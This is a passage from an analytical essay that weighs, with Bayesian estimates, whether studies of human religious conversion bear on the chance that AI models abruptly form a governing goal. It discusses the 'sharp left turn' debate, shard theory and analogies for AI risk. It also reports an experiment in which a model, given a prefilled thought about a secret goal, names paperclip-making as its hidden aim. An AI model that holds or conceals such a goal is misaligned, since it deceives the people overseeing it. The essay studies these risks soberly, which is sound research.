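0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.13

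The human record therefore raises the estimate from 10 to 13 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.34. By the limit just described, that ratio is possible only if human conversion had at most about a 74 percent chance of occurring given that models never form goals abruptly. If that chance was higher, 13 percent is too high an estimate.

All three inputs are illustrative. The starting estimate affects the final number most, but how far the human record moves that estimate depends most on the chance of a shared mechanism. If that chance is 10 percent, the new estimate can't exceed 19 percent, even if a shared mechanism made abrupt goal formation certain. If the chance is 1 percent and the other inputs keep their original values, the estimate rises only to 10.3 percent.

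The record could also lower the estimate. The panel studies suggest that converts' goals usually change modestly and slowly. If a shared mechanism therefore implied only a 5 percent chance of abrupt formation, the estimate would fall to 9.5 percent.

### The cases people remember

More than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana in November 1978, many after drinking cyanide. By early December, 98 percent of Americans had heard of it, according to the sociologist Eileen Barker's review *Religious Movements* (1986). Pollsters had found awareness that high only for Pearl Harbor and the atomic bomb. Journalists then tended to lump new religions together as "cults", although Jones's group was very different from most of them. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, so the event was not a clear example of adults adopting a new goal.

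In January 1979, a survey in Washington, DC, asked about a cult the researcher had made up. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disliked it. Barker also notes that people's accounts of their own conversions tend to become more selective over time.

Dramatic stories are weak evidence of how common dramatic conversions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people have converted and one in 100,000 of them changed as completely as Paul. That makes 1,000 such people, enough to produce a large collection of memoirs. If the rate were ten times lower, there would still be 100 of them, and most readers would never notice that there were fewer stories.

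Impressions of how many people join can be just as unreliable. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker recalls saying on British radio that the Unification Church had fewer than 150 members in the country. Many people had believed there were tens of thousands, and indignant listeners contacted the station. Students in Helsinki told her that Finland had no members, although she had drunk coffee with five Finnish members about half an hour earlier.

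To find out how often the church's methods worked, Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, although critics called the workshops brainwashing. A 1984 review of her book in The Spectator reported that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

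Galanter's American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, produced similar figures. He followed 104 people through a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and 9 percent eventually joined. Those who joined accepted the church's beliefs no more strongly than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties outside the group.

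Opponents of the church replied that 4 percent was a remarkable result for so short an event. They pointed out that only about 1 percent of the people at a Billy Graham crusade came forward when invited, and that those people then went back to their jobs and families. This comparison reasonably supports the idea that the workshops had some effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was close to irresistible, especially since people who agree to attend a religious workshop are probably more open to joining than most.

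Some of those who joined may also have changed little. Given the workshop evidence, a 40 percent chance of abrupt goal formation therefore seems high, even if people and networks share a mechanism.

The comparison has an important weakness, though, because a model can't leave training. Nearly a third of the people in Galanter's study who stayed beyond the first two days eventually joined. That figure may be a fairer comparison for a network, which has to complete its training, but the people who stayed had chosen to, and they already felt closer to the group than those who left. So neither figure can simply replace the 40 percent.

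### A general fact about learning?

The human record could be relevant to networks in three ways. It might reveal a general fact about learning systems, prove that goals can change abruptly in at least one kind of system, or give models examples to imitate.

A fact about learning systems in general would justify the largest change in the estimate for models, but the human record is a poor sample for finding one. All of the billions of people who have lived had human brains and grew up among other humans, so another million converts would teach us much more about people than about learning systems in general.

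A dispute about evolution raises the same problem. Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI systems' abilities after which the methods for keeping them safe stop working. They point out that human abilities leapt ahead very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this leap had a specific cause that doesn't apply to AI.

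Pope's explanation is that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes more than a billion adjustments over 20 years, but only genes carry over to the next generation, and they change slowly. Humans also pass on knowledge through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers already use most of their computing power to train a single large model, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

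Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. His analogy is a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would learn almost nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that human history should make us at least slightly more worried about a sudden leap in AI. If civilization had instead developed gradually over millions of years, and people had mostly tried to have as many descendants as possible, most of us would be less worried, so the actual history should move us in the other direction. The response adds that Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly by contributing to AI research or gathering its own training data, and that both processes look a lot like culture.

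The response is right that the ratio isn't exactly 1 unless we are certain what the cause is and that it is absent, but Pope's argument can still bring it very close to 1. The same test works for conversion. If nobody in recorded history had suddenly taken up a new purpose, the idea that a network might do so would seem a little stranger, so the human record must count for something.

How much the human record should move an estimate for models depends on what causes conversion, which researchers understand much less well than Pope thinks he understands the human leap. Some likely causes, such as imitation and control over what a recruit hears, have counterparts in training, but others, such as attachment to members and what a member would lose by leaving, have no good ones. This partial overlap makes a shared mechanism hard to rule out, but it is also a good reason to give one a low probability.

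Pope considers learning within a person's lifetime much more informative about AI than evolution is, because people, like networks, acquire their values through their own learning. He and Alex Turner built shard theory on this idea. For example, most people come to love their families, even though genes can't contain a description of anyone's particular family. Some process in human learning must turn fairly crude rewards into that love, and it might also operate in other learning systems.

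Sceptics reply that some of the causes of human kindness won't carry over to AI. For example, people have reason to treat each other well because they have roughly equal power, but a very powerful AI system might have no such reason. Defenders answer that nobody can tell what carries over without first understanding how human kindness works. They compare this to flight, where the same principles apply to birds and to aircraft that can lift far more.

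That is a good argument for studying how conversion works. It gives much less support to an estimate based on the fact that conversion happens, because its premise is that the mechanism matters and is still unknown. In the same way, someone who had watched birds but knew no aerodynamics would have had little idea how much an aircraft could carry.

### Choosing the comparison

A broader objection is that people choose analogies to fit the conclusion they already hold. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers readers to Matthew Barnett on how such analogies mislead. Barnett objects to most analogies for AI risk.

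One example in this debate compares AI to a hand-raised chimpanzee that may grow up to attack its keepers. Someone less worried could have chosen a golden retriever. Each example shows that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Estimating that would require collecting all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and counting how often each outcome occurred.

Critics of this view reply that nobody can think about an unprecedented system without comparing it to something. Even someone who only extends current trends assumes that the future will resemble the recent past. An explicit analogy at least makes its assumption easy to see and challenge. A comparison that fails on one point can still be useful on another, so it makes little sense to rule out comparisons with chimpanzees entirely.

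Both sides have a point. The workshop figures meet the demand for a full count better than Paul's conversion does, because they include the people who went home without converting. A similar count for networks would have to include the training runs in which no governing goal appeared.

### Proof that it can happen

Human conversion could also matter simply because it happens. If a person's goals have ever changed abruptly, then such a change is possible in at least some intelligent systems.

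The human record affects an estimate for models only to the extent that someone had thought sudden goal change might be impossible in any learning system. Suppose a person's estimate for models was 10 percent, and they had assigned a 5 percent chance to that impossibility. If the human record removes that doubt completely, the estimate rises to 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5 percent. If the doubt had been 50 percent, the estimate would double to 20 percent. But a doubt that large would be hard to defend, since small networks already switch strategies abruptly and the mathematics behind those switches isn't restricted to skills.

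The human evidence is also weaker than it seems. People do make sudden decisions, but the panel studies can't show that anyone's goals reorganized as quickly.

### Models that imitate converts

Language models learn from human writing, which includes Paul's story, Koestler's memoirs and many other accounts of conversion. A model could therefore produce something that looks like a conversion without sharing any mechanism with the people who converted.

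Marks and colleagues give an example of a model borrowing a goal in this way. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to say that its goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. They think the network produced a likely secret for an AI character, based on the AI characters in its training data.

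The human behaviour a model borrows can extend beyond a single claim. Marks and colleagues also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

The human record overrepresents sudden conversions and underrepresents slow ones, which makes it weaker evidence about learning in general. But the same bias makes the record more relevant to imitation, because models are trained on these exaggerated accounts. If a model imitates converts, it may well imitate the sudden change the accounts describe.

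Even so, for imitation to satisfy the hypothesis, training would have to make the convert the model's default character, and that character would have to act on its new aim in task after task. The paperclip goal appeared in one reply, after researchers had written the start of the thought, and the rest of the answer was harmless. The training text also contains far more people who keep roughly the same aims from one page to the next than people who convert.

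Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant much as one would about a person, and this approach has explained some odd results. For instance, after researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which makes sense if the training suggested a nineteenth-century speaker.

The approach Marks and colleagues take is good for predicting which traits will go together, since a network learns those associations from what people write, but much less useful for predicting how fast a change will happen. The speed at which training changes a network depends on factors such as the size of each step, the data and the arrangement of the weights, even if the text describes a man who changed overnight. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

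A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.3 seems reasonable for the human record, with some chance that the true figure is slightly below 1. Someone who started at 10 percent would end up between 10 and 13 percent. This is a judgement, and people who see more in common between brains and networks could defend a higher ratio.

### Evidence from models themselves

An experiment on a model can move the estimate much more than the human record can, because its result depends directly on what networks do. Suppose a test of successive checkpoints detects an abrupt new goal 80 percent of the time when one has formed, and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when none has. A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 16, and would raise a 10 percent estimate that such a goal formed in that training run to 64 percent. A negative result would lower the same 10 percent estimate to about 2 percent.

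Pope likewise argues that forecasts about AI should rest mostly on evidence from AI development. The human comparison would already have misled people about emergent misalignment, since someone who had studied only converts would hardly have expected it to be so easy to reverse.

The existing experiments, however, are much weaker evidence about the abrupt-goal hypothesis than the imaginary test would be, because most of them scored only single replies. Many of their results would be likely whether or not a larger training run could produce a governing goal, so their likelihood ratios aren't far from 1 either. They still outweigh the human record on questions they tested directly, such as how a character spreads across subjects and how easily it reverses.

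The evidence is thinnest for long-running agents with memory, which might save notes for months, choose some of their own tasks and exchange messages with other agents. All of these features are present in converts' lives and absent from ordinary fine-tuning. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* reports a related point by the researcher Steven Byrnes, that people and the game-playing program AlphaZero can keep learning by themselves but the language models he was discussing could not. He expected future models to gain this ability.

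The human record should count for more with agents like these, because a shared mechanism is more plausible and there are fewer experiments to weigh against it. If the chance of a shared mechanism were 30 percent and the other inputs stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 10 to 19 percent.

But the hypothesis concerns training, so a goal that an agent took up only through its notes would need a separate estimate.
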